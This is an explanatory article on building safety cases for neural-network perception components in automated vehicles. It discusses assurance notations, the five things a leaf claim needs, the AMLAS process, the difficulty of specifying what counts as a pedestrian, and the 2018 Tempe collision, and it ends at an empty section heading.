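# Safety claims about machine-learned sensors and perception components: why they are hard to support and what research would support them

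## Assurance cases, leaf claims and learned sensors

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system has some stated property. When that property is acceptable safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. The company that builds the system usually writes the case, and an assessor or regulator reads it and looks for flaws. The practice developed in the nuclear, offshore oil and process industries. Rushby (2015) recounts in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* that early cases there were narratives about how a plant worked and how its designers had dealt with its hazards. They became explicit step-by-step arguments as computers took over more of the control. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) report in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* that standards and regulations now require assurance cases for cars, rail signalling, nuclear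 power, defence, and oil and gas.

Some systems that need a safety case now rely on a trained neural network to interpret signals from a camera, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). The driverless car is the usual example. Its safety case must include a claim that the network reports what is on the road, and this claim has turned out to be very hard to support.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

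Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is one of two common notations for assurance cases. Claims are assertions about the system, evidence is the factual basis, and arguments link the two. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) point out in *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance* that a top claim such as "the system is adequately secure" is too vague for any test to support or refute. The writer therefore splits it into subclaims until evidence can directly support or refute the last ones. CAE offers five standard moves for this. Concretion makes a claim more precise, decomposition divides it, substitution swaps it for a claim about an equivalent object, calculation derives a value, and evidence incorporation attaches the evidence.

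The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) was developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. In the GSN standard that the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) published in 2021, claims are called goals and drawn as rectangles, and references to evidence are called solutions and drawn as circles. Parallelograms represent strategies, which explain how subgoals support their parent goal. Other shapes represent context, assumptions and justifications. GSN differs from CAE mostly in how it is drawn. In either notation, the diagram records an argument that somebody asserts, but does not make that argument true.

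No test could settle the claim "the car does not hit stopped vehicles", because it covers every road and all weather and allows no exceptions. A concretion step replaces it with a narrower claim, such as this one with invented numbers: on motorways, in daylight and dry weather, at up to 100 km/h, the car hits a vehicle standing in its lane in at most ten of every million encounters. At 100 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 64 metres to stop and travels another 28 during a one-second delay, so the designers want the obstacle reported at 100 metres.

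| Content | In CAE | In GSN |
|---|---|---|
| The car does not hit stopped vehicles | Top claim | Goal |
| In the stated conditions it hits one in at most 10 of a million encounters | Claim, reached by concretion | Goal, with the conditions as context |
| The detector, a network that reads the front camera, fails to report the vehicle at 100 metres in at most 8 of a million encounters | Subclaim | Goal |
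| Braking starts more than a second after the report in at most 1 of a million | Subclaim | Goal |
| The brakes deliver less than 6 metres per second squared in at most 1 of a million | Subclaim | Goal |
| No collision happens without one of these three failures | Side claim | Assumption, or a goal of its own |
| Report of a detector test on labelled images | Evidence | Solution |

The detector claim is a *leaf claim*, which means it rests directly on evidence, with no further claims beneath it. (Some writers call the evidence itself the leaf.) The test report that supports it is a document, which may be careless or incomplete but is not something the case asserts. GSN marks this difference by requiring a goal to be written as a sentence with a verb and a solution as a noun phrase. An assumption may also be at the bottom of a case, but nothing supports it, and the writer asks the reader to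 accept it.

The leaf claim is that the detector does what its requirements specify. A detector can meet every written requirement and still lack the property people wanted if the requirements left something out. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems for the British defence laboratory Dstl, therefore treat the move from "the component has property P" to "the component meets requirements R" as a step that needs its own justification. The writer of the safety argument has to show that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid.

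Even at the leaf, the argument from evidence to claim has two parts. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, distinguish a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". We might measure that the detector missed none of 10,000 stopped vehicles in a test set, but the useful claim is that it will miss at most eight in a million on the road. Connecting the two requires an outside theory, in this case a theory of sampling. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in returning aircraft and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. The count was accurate, but it covered only aircraft that had returned. Abraham Wald inferred that those with heavy engine damage had not, and advised putting armour where the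 holes were fewest. A detector's test score can mislead in the same way, because it covers only the images somebody was able to collect.

### Side claims and defeaters

The split into three subclaims works only if every possible collision involves a late report, late braking or weak braking. This condition is a *side claim*, a claim that justifies a step of the argument. It is false as stated in the table, because a lorry might hit the car from behind and push it into the stopped vehicle. If W is the side claim, S is the subclaims taken together and C is their parent, the step has the form "if W, then S implies C", which is logically equivalent to "W and S together imply C". A side claim is therefore logically another subclaim, but writers state it separately because readers overlook it. If the side claim holds, the parent claim follows by addition, because the chance that at least one of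 the three failures occurs is at most the sum of their chances, whether or not they are independent, and 8 + 1 + 1 = 10.

A *defeater* is a stated reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim false. If the maker's own fleet had logged 30 missed vehicles in 100,000 encounters, or 300 per million, that would rebut the detector claim. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, and it leaves open whether the claim is true. If all the test images come from summer but the car will also drive in winter, the detector may work very well in winter, but the test gives no reason to believe that it does. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, give the example of a test oracle, the means by which testers judge whether a result is correct. Engineers had checked the oracle thoroughly, but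 against the previous version of the system. The requirements had since changed a little, and the check gave no evidence that the oracle was correct for the changed ones.

In Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 scheme, a claim challenged by a defeater counts as unsupported, but not necessarily false, until somebody refutes the defeater, repairs the case or the system, or accepts what is left as a residual doubt. A false subclaim also does not make its parent claim false. If the detector misses too many vehicles, this argument for the car's safety fails, but the car might still be safe for another reason, such as a good radar.

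Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases and found that defeaters were among the most common ways of checking confidence, along with peer review and checklists. But *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 46 papers, found that documentation of defeaters was ad hoc and inconsistent. This makes it hard for a later reviewer to learn why somebody raised a doubt or how the team settled it.

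### Rushby's rule

A step in an assurance case is deductive if the parent claim must be true whenever its subclaims are, and inductive if they only make it likely. Rushby proposed that every step from subclaims to a parent claim should be deductive, and that only the steps from evidence to the lowest claims, called leaf claims, should be inductive. An assessor weighs the evidence for each leaf claim and accepts the claim if the weight passes some threshold.

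One of his reasons is practical. Real cases are too large to hold in mind at once, so assessors must be able to check them one step at a time. Assessors can do this with deductive steps. An inductive step has a gap, and an assessor who accepts the gap because something elsewhere in the case makes up for it is no longer checking that step on its own.

His other reason is that writers cannot estimate the size of a gap they leave in the argument. If the subclaims p₁ to pₙ only suggest the parent claim c, then either some missing premise a would make the step deductive or the step is a fallacy. Writers who know anything about a should put it into the argument, and those who know nothing about it cannot estimate how much doubt it brings. This reasoning is perhaps a little too simple, since an engineer might know from experience how often arguments of a certain kind go wrong without knowing what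 is missing from this one. But few fields have such experience, and for learned sensors it hardly exists.

Rushby accepts that strictly deductive steps are very hard to write, but argues that assurance is hard and that induction only appears to make an argument easier. He also guesses that his rule will suit claims that software is correct better than claims that a whole system is safe. In their 2020 manifesto, *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby are somewhat more lenient. They allow inductive steps where these are strictly necessary, and suggest marking such a step in a draft with a side claim that reads "something missing here" and has no evidence under it.

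If the writers keep to the rule, all the empirical doubt in a case is about whether the evidence supports the claims it is attached to. In the example, the sum of 8, 1 and 1 is not in doubt. Doubt about the brakes concerns the evidence for the brake claim, and doubt about whether the list of failures is complete concerns the evidence for the side claim. The rule moves doubt without reducing it. This is awkward for the detector, because nearly everything contentious (what counts as a stopped vehicle, whether the test images resemble the road, how a score on images becomes a rate per encounter) ends up in the single step from a test report to a leaf claim. The writers can address this within the rule by expanding the leaf, so that each of these matters becomes a claim with its own evidence.

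### What a perception component does

A perception component turns sensor data into statements about the surroundings. Classification assigns one label, such as "lorry", to a whole image or a piece cut out of it. Detection finds the objects in an image, puts a box around each and labels it. Segmentation labels every pixel as road, vehicle, sky and so on. A neural network that does any of this is in effect a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Nobody writes a rule for recognising a vehicle, because a training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs agree well enough with the labels on a large collection of examples, the *training data*. Engineers measure the network on *test data*, which they kept out of training, because a network may do well on the images it learned from and badly on new ones.

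The answer that the engineers take as correct for an image is the *ground truth*. Usually it is a human label, so for a detector the annotators are the test oracle, and doubts about their work undercut the test. An output that differs from the ground truth is a misperception. If the ground truth contains a vehicle and the detector reports none, that is a *false negative*; if the detector reports a vehicle where there is none, a *false positive*. Two ratios summarise them:

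recall = correct detections / (correct detections + false negatives)

precision = correct detections / (correct detections + false positives)

Suppose the test images contain 1,000 stopped vehicles, and the detector puts out 1,045 boxes, of which 950 match a real vehicle. There are 50 false negatives and 95 false positives, so recall is 95% and precision is about 91%. These figures depend on the convention for counting a match. Testers commonly divide the area shared by the detector's box and the vehicle's labeled box by the total area the two cover, and require a result of at least one half. A stricter convention lowers both recall and precision for the same detector.

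Engineers can also trade precision against recall. The network gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1, and engineers discard boxes that score below a chosen cut-off. Lowering the cut-off raises recall but usually lowers precision. A car would then miss fewer vehicles but brake hard for no reason more often, which is also dangerous on a motorway. The confidence score is an output of the network and is different from an assessor's confidence in a claim.

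A recall of 95% means 50,000 misses per million vehicles in single images, while the leaf claim allows eight per million encounters. The two figures are not directly comparable, because each encounter produces dozens of images or more. Any such figure also holds only under certain conditions. The places, weather, light and traffic in which a system is meant to work form its *operating domain* (called the "operational design domain" in standards), which in the example is dry motorways by day.

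### How engineers close the leaf for a conventional sensor

Safety cases contained claims about sensors long before trained networks existed. For example, a wheel-speed sensor counts the teeth of a ring as they turn past it, and a pressure transmitter typically measures how far a thin diaphragm bends. The leaf claim for the transmitter might be that its reading stays within some small error of the true pressure, and that its rate of undetected failure does not exceed a given limit.

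Calibration supports the accuracy part. A technician applies known pressures from a reference instrument, whose accuracy is traceable to a national standard, and compares the sensor's readings with them. A few pressures are enough, because engineers can use the physics of the diaphragm to predict the readings in between. Type tests then expose samples of the design to heat, cold, vibration and electrical interference to show that the error stays small in the conditions of use.

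The certification company exida lists 37 dangerous undetected failures per billion hours for one version of the Rosemount 3051S pressure transmitter, or about one in 3,000 years of running a single device. It lists another 260 dangerous failures per billion hours that the instrument's own diagnostics or the controller connected to it would detect. exida states that these figures exclude wear and apply only within the product's useful life. For a variant of the same transmitter, exida also audited the maker's development process, reviewed a detailed safety case and examined failure data from the field, all under IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics.

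That leaves the instrument's software, which is small enough and precisely enough specified for engineers to check it against its specification, though this can still be laborious. Manufacturers often sell "smart" sensors, which process their signal digitally, as black boxes, and in many cases have stopped making the analogue kind. *Justification of Smart Sensors for Nuclear Applications* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2005) reports research that the British nuclear industry had to sponsor on how to justify these sensors. Engineers knew what to look for in the design, and their difficulty was getting access to it.

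Engineers can also gather all of this evidence for a camera and the detector that processes its images. They can calibrate the lens, shake the housing, look up failure rates for the chip and inspect the code. Bloomfield and colleagues (2019) inspected the code of YOLO, a widely used open-source vision program, and found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero, and missing checks that could let wrong weights into the network. These faults are worth fixing, and with all of them fixed the program would compute exactly what the trained weights specify. But the fixes would not show whether it would report a vehicle standing 100 metres ahead. There is no formula for "vehicle" to check the weights against, and no reference instrument that gives the right answer for an arbitrary stretch of road.

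## Why the claim about a learned sensor is hard to close

The Dstl report by Bloomfield and colleagues at Adelard, a London consultancy, contains a template for the part of a safety case that deals with a learned sensor. The template is an argument with blanks for the details of a particular system, and it starts from the claim "Sensor has property P". Its example is a camera with a network that classifies the objects in view. P comes from the safety analysis of the whole system. For the motorway detector, P would be that it fails to report a stopped vehicle at 100 metres in at most eight of a million encounters.

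### The Adelard template

The template separates the network's requirements from the sensor's other requirements, such as withstanding heat and damp. Type tests and bench tests cover these other requirements, as they would for any sensor. The remaining claim, that the network meets its requirements for recognising objects, needs evidence from both development and trials.

The development evidence has to show that this type of network suits the task, that the software tools are trustworthy, that the data are adequate, and that competent people followed a sound training process. Trials range from simulation, through tests of the real hardware with artificial input and tests on a closed track, to drives on public roads. In simulation, engineers can stage accidents safely and repeat them exactly, but the images may differ from what a camera would record. Public roads provide real images, but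 engineers can hardly ever repeat an event and often cannot find out where a fault arose.

A side claim has to justify how the development evidence and the trial evidence combine, which Bloomfield and colleagues call "extremely important and technically challenging". They propose that the development evidence gives the assessor an initial degree of belief in the network, which the trials then raise or lower. They point to a cautious form of Bayesian inference (the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence) that could do this. But the method needs a starting probability, and the template has no procedure for deriving one from a record of data checks and training runs.

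Bloomfield and colleagues also list 18 defeaters for this part of the case, with possible remedies. Most of the remedies are ordinary engineering, such as audits of the test equipment, longer trials or guidelines for the annotators. They call for further research on two of the defeaters. The first is the lack of validated models for inferring a sensor's reliability from the evidence, for which they also suggest using more sophisticated models. The second is the difficulty of comparing and combining performance metrics for networks, for which further research is the only remedy they offer. Neither problem concerns the quality of the evidence, so a team could run faultless trials on good data and still have no accepted way to turn the results into a failure rate.

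### An 87% detector and 89 crashes

The report also gives examples, described there as rather speculative, of claims that the evidence available in 2021 might support. One claim about the sensor is that YOLOv3, a version of the vision program YOLO, correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. This is based on a test in which the program achieved a recall of at least 0.87. Even this short inference changes the quantity measured, from the share of traffic lights detected to the share of images in which they are correctly identified.

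Another example is the claim, made with 95% confidence, that the whole car has at most 89 crashes per million miles. For ordinary cars in the United States, Bloomfield and colleagues put the rate at about 2 in a footnote and 4.7 in an appendix. The evidence for the 89 is 110 disengagements, in which the safety driver took over or the system gave up control, in 1.4 million miles of test driving. That is just under 80 disengagements per million miles, and 89 appears to be the upper confidence limit on that rate, with every disengagement counted as a crash. This is pessimistic, since simulations by Waymo, Google's driverless-car company, suggested that only about one in five manual disengagements would have ended in a collision. If the ordinary rate is 2, the evidence could not rule out that the car was some forty times as dangerous as an ordinary one, but it did not show that it was.

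The detector's 87% can't be connected to the car's 89 without knowing how many lights the car meets per mile, how many images it takes of each, whether the detector keeps missing the same light, what the car does after a miss, and how often running a red light ends in a crash. A recall of 87% may cause only delay if the car stops wherever its map shows a light and the detector reports none. But if the detector misses one particular red light in every image, the car may drive through it, even with an overall recall of 99%.

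No one can infer the detector's reliability from the car's performance either. The public reports that California requires from companies testing driverless cars do not identify the component at fault. They probably also omit many sensor failures, because a company has nothing to report when another part of the system makes up for a missed light.

### Five things a leaf claim needs

The difficulty is more general than this example, and it has the form of an argument with five premises. An assessor can accept a leaf claim about how often a sensor fails only if the case supplies:

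1. a property precise enough for the claim to be false;
2. a measurement of that property;
3. samples from the conditions of use;
4. an inference from those samples that is strong enough for the required rate;
5. a reason to think the result still holds after the system or its surroundings change.

Engineers can usually supply all five for a conventional sensor and its software, but only part of each for a learned sensor, so the claim about it is not fully supported.

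A conventional component has a specification. If a pressure transmitter's reading must stay within a stated error of the true pressure, a single reading outside that error disproves the claim that the transmitter meets its specification. Engineers train a network when nobody can write such a specification. In the account given by *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), engineers have pairs (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ) of images and labels, and they assume that some unknown function f produced each label from its image. Training then looks for a function h that approximates f. The claim that h is close to f on new images is not yet precise, because the engineers know f only at the n labelled images. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, recommended that the standard set different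 requirements depending on whether engineers can specify a function. Engineers still lack a way to state requirements on perception that also covers images without labels.

For a camera, human labels replace the reference instrument, and a metric such as recall gives every missed object the same weight. A lorry missed at 300 metres lowers recall as much as one missed at 30 metres. Engineers can weight errors by distance or speed, but they would still need evidence that a better score means fewer accidents, and that evidence is largely missing.

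Physics lets engineers infer how a pressure transmitter will behave from checks at a few pressures, but they have no comparable theory for images. A single high-definition frame contains more than six million numbers, and good results on some frames do not guarantee good results on others. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a traffic-light detector whose training data included images from Germany, the United States and Brazil. Its average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall, was 0.85 on German test images, 0.55 on Brazilian ones and 0.51 on American ones. Engineers would need a measure of how closely test images resemble the images a component will receive on the road, and a result that bounds how much the failure rate can differ between the two.

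Tests alone cannot establish very low failure rates, even for conventional software. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts the usual requirement for critical systems at less than one failure in a billion demands. Engineers meet it by combining tests with a near-complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an understanding infeasible for learned components at present, because developers arrive at a network's behaviour by experiment and cannot explain it in detail. The whole claim then has to rest on test samples. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome the many recent methods that make networks more reliable, but distinguish this from assurance, which requires a justified claim that failures will stay below some bound. A much better understanding of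 trained networks or a much more powerful statistical method would help.

**Validity after change.** Engineers who edit conventional software can compare the old code with the new, trace which functions the edit affects and repeat the relevant tests, but retraining a network may change every weight at once. Moving a finished network to the car's computer can also alter it, because engineers often have to store the weights with fewer digits to make the network fit. Bloomfield and colleagues think test results from earlier versions of a network probably cannot support a reliability claim about a new one, because nobody can explain how the versions are related. A bound on how much retraining can worsen the failure rate would let engineers keep some of the old evidence.

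Success with one of these does not make up for failure with another. Even a perfectly representative set of images is of little use if the metric ignores distance. One can dispute whether a leaf needs all five, as discussed in the objections below, but most practitioners accept the list in some form and try to satisfy it through a disciplined development process.

### AMLAS

Researchers at the University of York devised the best-known such process, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages, which run alongside the development of a network. At the end of each, the team fills in a GSN argument pattern with the documents it has produced. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a stop-sign detector.

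| Stage | What the team produces | In the stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, whatever its technology | Detect a sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames; report a sign that is not there in under 1% of frames; place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position |
| 2. Requirements | Performance and robustness requirements in terms that suit a network, and reasons why they capture the first set | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
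| 3. Data | Data requirements and separate sets for development, internal tests and verification | German images without the signs that Britain does not use; synthetic images to make up for a lack of heavy rain |
| 4. Learning | The network, a log of design decisions and the internal test results | A YOLO network that starts from the weights of one built for a driverless truck |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that played no part in development, and mathematical proofs where feasible | Extra images of hard cases, and the density of fog at which the network no longer meets its requirement |
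| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions, integration tests and arrangements for monitoring | The same tests again after conversion for the car's computer |

AMLAS is useful because it requires a team to trace each requirement on the network back to a hazard of the whole system, and to record why it thought its data were good enough. Teams have used it for a wildfire alarm and for software that recommends sepsis treatment, among other things. But a team can complete every document and still leave the leaf claim open, as the stop-sign example shows.

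A detector can meet the requirement from stage 2 and still fail the one from stage 1. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off for the confidence score varies, and *mean* average precision is its average over the classes of object. Suppose a detector finds stop signs in exactly 90% of the frames that contain them, places them perfectly and never raises a false alarm. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.90, where the curve ends, so the area is 0.90 and the detector meets the requirement from stage 2. Yet it misses signs in 10% of those frames, twice as many as the requirement from stage 1 allows. Paterson and colleagues say that the team must show that the new requirement satisfies the original ones, and they compare candidate networks directly on missed and false signs. But the team cannot show this for the stage 2 threshold, which is the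 one it tests in stage 5.

The data stage depends on a list of features that may affect the detector. The example has six features, three with four levels and three with three, which makes 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations. The team needs images of every combination that can occur, which is already demanding. The list also comes from discussions with experts, so it omits any feature that none of them thought of.

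The verification images in stage 5 deliberately include more difficult cases than usual. This is a good way to find faults, but the score does not estimate how often the detector fails in ordinary traffic. To estimate that from the score, the team would need the probability of each kind of input in actual use (the operational profile), which AMLAS does not require. The AMLAS pattern does include a claim that the test data are sufficient to verify the intent of the requirement, which the team supports with a document called a justification. AMLAS can ensure that this document exists, but the team has to work out the reasoning in it.

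Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that they leave several questions unanswered, including how to define precise metrics for safety requirements, how to justify the demands on the data from a safety perspective, and how to monitor whether requirements and evidence remain valid through the system's life. These questions are close to the problems of the missing property, measurement, samples and validity after change. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) also raises the last problem, criticising AMLAS for concentrating on the period before release.

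An independent trial of the method supports this reading. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, a simulated emergency brake for avoiding pedestrians. They believed this was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its inventors. Although they chose a minimal operating domain, the safety case was still large, because AMLAS requires 34 documents and other items of evidence. They consider the evidence sufficient for SMIRK, which is plausible because the test images come from the same simulated world in which the brake has to work, and the simulator holds the exact position of every pedestrian. A brake for real streets has neither advantage. Borg and colleagues warn that synthetic images are especially weak as negative examples (images without a pedestrian), presumably because a real street contains many more things that look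 a little like a pedestrian. They also found that the formula for choosing between candidate networks determines important trade-offs, so the whole team has to agree on it.

### Human drivers and ordinary software

One objection to the five-part argument is that it applies equally to people, whom authorities license to drive and fly without any specification of sight. An examiner checks a learner driver's eyes and watches them drive for perhaps an hour, without asking for a definition of "vehicle" or a set of representative images. If that is enough for people, it is hard to see why a network should need more.

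A short driving test is enough for a person because the examiner already knows a great deal about human learners. People see in much the same way and make familiar mistakes, and there are accident statistics for millions of them, so the test only has to establish that this learner is a normal member of the group. A network belongs to no such group, so it might read every number plate correctly and still fail to notice a lorry lying on its side, and an hour on the road would be unlikely to reveal this. Paterson and colleagues point out that requirements for people can leave much implicit because people bring general intelligence to a task, whereas engineers have to spell out the same knowledge for a learned component. *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026), which compares the assurance of people, software and learned components, also lists dependence on data and limited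 explainability among the characteristics that challenge established methods.

But the objection does show that a specification of sight is not always necessary. Given a long enough accident record, a regulator could trust a driver whose perception nobody can specify, and a fleet of identical cars could in principle build up such a record. That record would support a claim about the whole car, but not the claim about the sensor. It would also apply to only one version of the network, because next year's version may drive differently, whereas new human drivers have the same kind of eyes as current ones.

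The other objection is that conventional safety cases also depend on evidence about process. The certification of the pressure transmitter included an audit of how its maker develops products, and it is hard to derive a failure rate from the fact that a team reviewed its code. On this view, assessors who accept such evidence for ordinary software should accept the AMLAS documents too.

The objection is right that going from "the team worked carefully" to a number takes judgement in both cases, but with conventional software the assessor can also inspect the code. According to *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), conventional methods aim to show that software meets requirements which engineers derived systematically, and they also target particular faults, such as division by zero. An assessor who doubts the record of this work can find the lines that implement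 a requirement and look for the fault. This is part of the near-complete understanding that Bloomfield and Rushby describe. The assessor can't check a record of careful labelling and training in this way, because nobody can read the weights and confirm that the model will detect a stopped vehicle.

Engineers also have decades of experience with conventional software in service, which gives them some idea of how much careful development reduces failures. Researchers could gather similar evidence for learned sensors by tracking many of them in use and comparing their failure rates with their development records, including how annotators checked labels, which weather the data covered, and how independent the final test was. Without such a study, an assessor has little basis for deciding how much a complete set of AMLAS documents should raise the estimated probability that a detector stays within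 its limit.

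## What it means to perceive correctly: the specification problem

A claim about a detector's errors makes sense only if each image has a right answer, given by the unknown function that training is meant to approximate. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) calls this function T. T(x) is the true description of a sensor input x, and a component C misperceives x whenever C(x) ≠ T(x). For an object detector, T(x) is a set of labelled boxes. Specifying the task means stating T so that somebody can work out T(x) without looking at what C does.

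A switch that must trip above 3 bar can be specified in one line: T(p) = 1 if p > 3, and 0 otherwise. This defines the correct output for every pressure, including those nobody has tested.

### Why "pedestrian" has no such line

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes the Merriam-Webster definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot", and suggests that "person" might be a better term for a specification. The dictionary definition excludes a child in a pushchair and a man who has fallen over in the road, but "person" also includes the drivers of other cars.

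Better wording would not solve the specification problem, because the input to T is a grid of pixel values, and no single value shows whether a person is present. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) calls the pedestrian an "emergent phenomenon" from the perspective of pixel values. Defining a pedestrian as something with a head, a torso and legs would not help, because we would then need a function to recognize each of the three, and nobody can write those down either.

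The notation also hides the fact that truth depends on the scene, while the component receives only an image of it. Two scenes can produce the same image, as when a distant person and a distant post both appear as the same dozen grey pixels. No function of the image can be right about both, so T does not strictly exist for such images, however well we define our words. A second sensor, such as a lidar, makes these cases rarer.

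In practice, engineers use examples instead of a definition of correct perception. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) describes the training data as an implicit specification that is not mathematically precise. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* suggests that perception of human categories may be "inherently unspecifiable".

### A bad specification or a bad detector

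A car can fail to detect a person because the specification is wrong or because the detector doesn't meet it. Suppose the labelling guide defines pedestrians as people who stand or walk, and the detector misses a man in a wheelchair. The detector meets its specification, so the specification is at fault. If the guide includes wheelchair users and the detector still misses him, the detector's performance is at fault. Tests reveal only the second fault, because the annotators who label the test images follow the same guide. The 2023 paper on uncertainty uses the term *semantic gap* for the difference between the intended function and the specified one.

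*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) divides the specification in two. The concept specification lists what the component has to perceive, such as a pedestrian's pose, extent and activity, and the factors that affect how pedestrians look, such as clothing, lighting and how much of them is hidden. The performance specification gives the range, timing and permitted uncertainty for each driving scenario. Engineers have some idea of how to write the performance specification. The concept specification is harder to write, which becomes clear when one applies a real labelling scheme to awkward cases.

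In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) relabelled the pedestrians in KITTI, a collection of German street scenes. They replaced the question "Is this a pedestrian?" with two easier ones, whether the object is a real human and what the person is doing, and asked at least 11 annotators each question. They calculated each object's "pedestrian" score by multiplying the share who answered "real human" by the share who chose walking, running or standing.

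A woman pushing a bicycle should score close to 1, though someone still has to decide whether her box includes the bicycle. A man in a wheelchair should score close to 0 because he is sitting. That is reasonable if the dataset has a separate class for seated people, but dangerous if the rest of the car is designed as if only "pedestrians" cross the road. A face on a poster should also score close to 0 because it is not a real human, provided that the annotators can tell from the surroundings that it is a poster. If someone is 90% hidden behind a van, 7 of 11 annotators might see a human and 7 of 11 might see someone walking, which gives a score of 0.64 × 0.64, or about 0.4. At a cut-off of 0.5, this person is not a pedestrian, although a majority answered yes to each question. A careful driver would slow down anyway, so the best output might be "possibly a person", which a yes-or-no specification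 does not allow.

Nobody knows how many more such cases there are. It would help to record how often cars in service encounter people the labelling guide does not cover. A low rate of new cases would be some evidence that the guide is nearly complete.

### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct how the system had classified her.

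The system used an object's class to predict where the object would go. It combined the object's earlier positions with a goal typical of the class. For example, it expected a vehicle in a lane to continue along the lane. Objects of the class "other" had no goal, and the system treated them as static. Whenever an object's class changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
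|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the left lane and static, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

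Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it treated her as a new object with no history of movement. Whenever a class lasted long enough for its goal to take effect, the system predicted that she would move along the road instead of across it. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour and was roughly 22 metres from her. It needed about 27 metres to stop at the system's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared. The system then delayed braking for another second, which Uber had intended as protection against false alarms. The safety driver had been looking down towards her phone. Perception was therefore only one of several failures.

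The perception claim that mattered in this crash was that the predicted path of anyone on the road covers the place they are about to enter. It was false until 1.2 seconds before impact, and scores on single images do not measure it. The claim "The system detects an object on the road at 100 metres" would have been true, since the radar detected the woman at about 107 metres. The claim "The system classifies people on foot as pedestrians" was false throughout. But if a labelling guide had put a person with a bicycle in the class "bicycle", most of the outputs in the last 2.6 seconds would have been correct, and the car would still have hit her.

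The fault was partly in performance, because the system kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, and partly in the specification, because the system did not assign even a recognised pedestrian the goal of crossing unless a crosswalk was near. It might still have predicted the crossing from her speed if it had classified her steadily. Uber knew that people crossed away from crosswalks. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, their operators had occasionally met people crossing there or elsewhere between junctions, and operator training covered such crossings.

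Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to account for people crossing the road anywhere. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through the new version, which classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres and began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. But that version contained many changes, so we can't tell which would have been enough.

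### Requirements derived from hazards

Engineers can specify what information a car needs about pedestrians even if nobody can define a pedestrian. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) starts from the requirement that a car shall stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing, and derives requirements for the detector from it. When the car is 50 metres away, the detector has to identify every pedestrian on the crossing or within a metre of it, miss each one in at most one frame in five, and place each within 50 centimetres of the true position.

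These requirements are precise enough to test, and each comes with a reason. An occasional miss is harmless, for example, because the component that receives the detections ignores changes that last a single frame. Some of the reasons are weaker than others. The 50-metre figure is based on a car that is travelling at 60 km/h and slows by 20 km/h per second, but such a car stops in 25 metres. The other 25 metres must be either an error or a margin of 1.5 seconds that Gauerhof and colleagues do not explain. The limit of one missed frame in five has no stated time window. Over ten seconds at 30 frames per second, it would permit 60 misses in a row, during which the car travels 33 metres. The 50-centimetre figure is a judgement about what margin is sufficient.

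A more serious problem is that the requirements still use the word "pedestrian" without defining it. Another requirement is that all pedestrians in the data be correctly labelled, which assumes that annotators already know what counts as one. Gauerhof and colleagues also assume, to keep the example concrete, that people cross only at the crossing. That is reasonable in an illustration, but a similar assumption failed in Tempe, where a detector could have located the woman to within 50 centimetres in every frame and still not prevented the collision. Salay and colleagues call the illustration compelling but point out that it gives no general way to derive a component's requirements from the car's. Their own method starts from the sequences of misperceptions that can cause a crash.

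### Human sight as the standard

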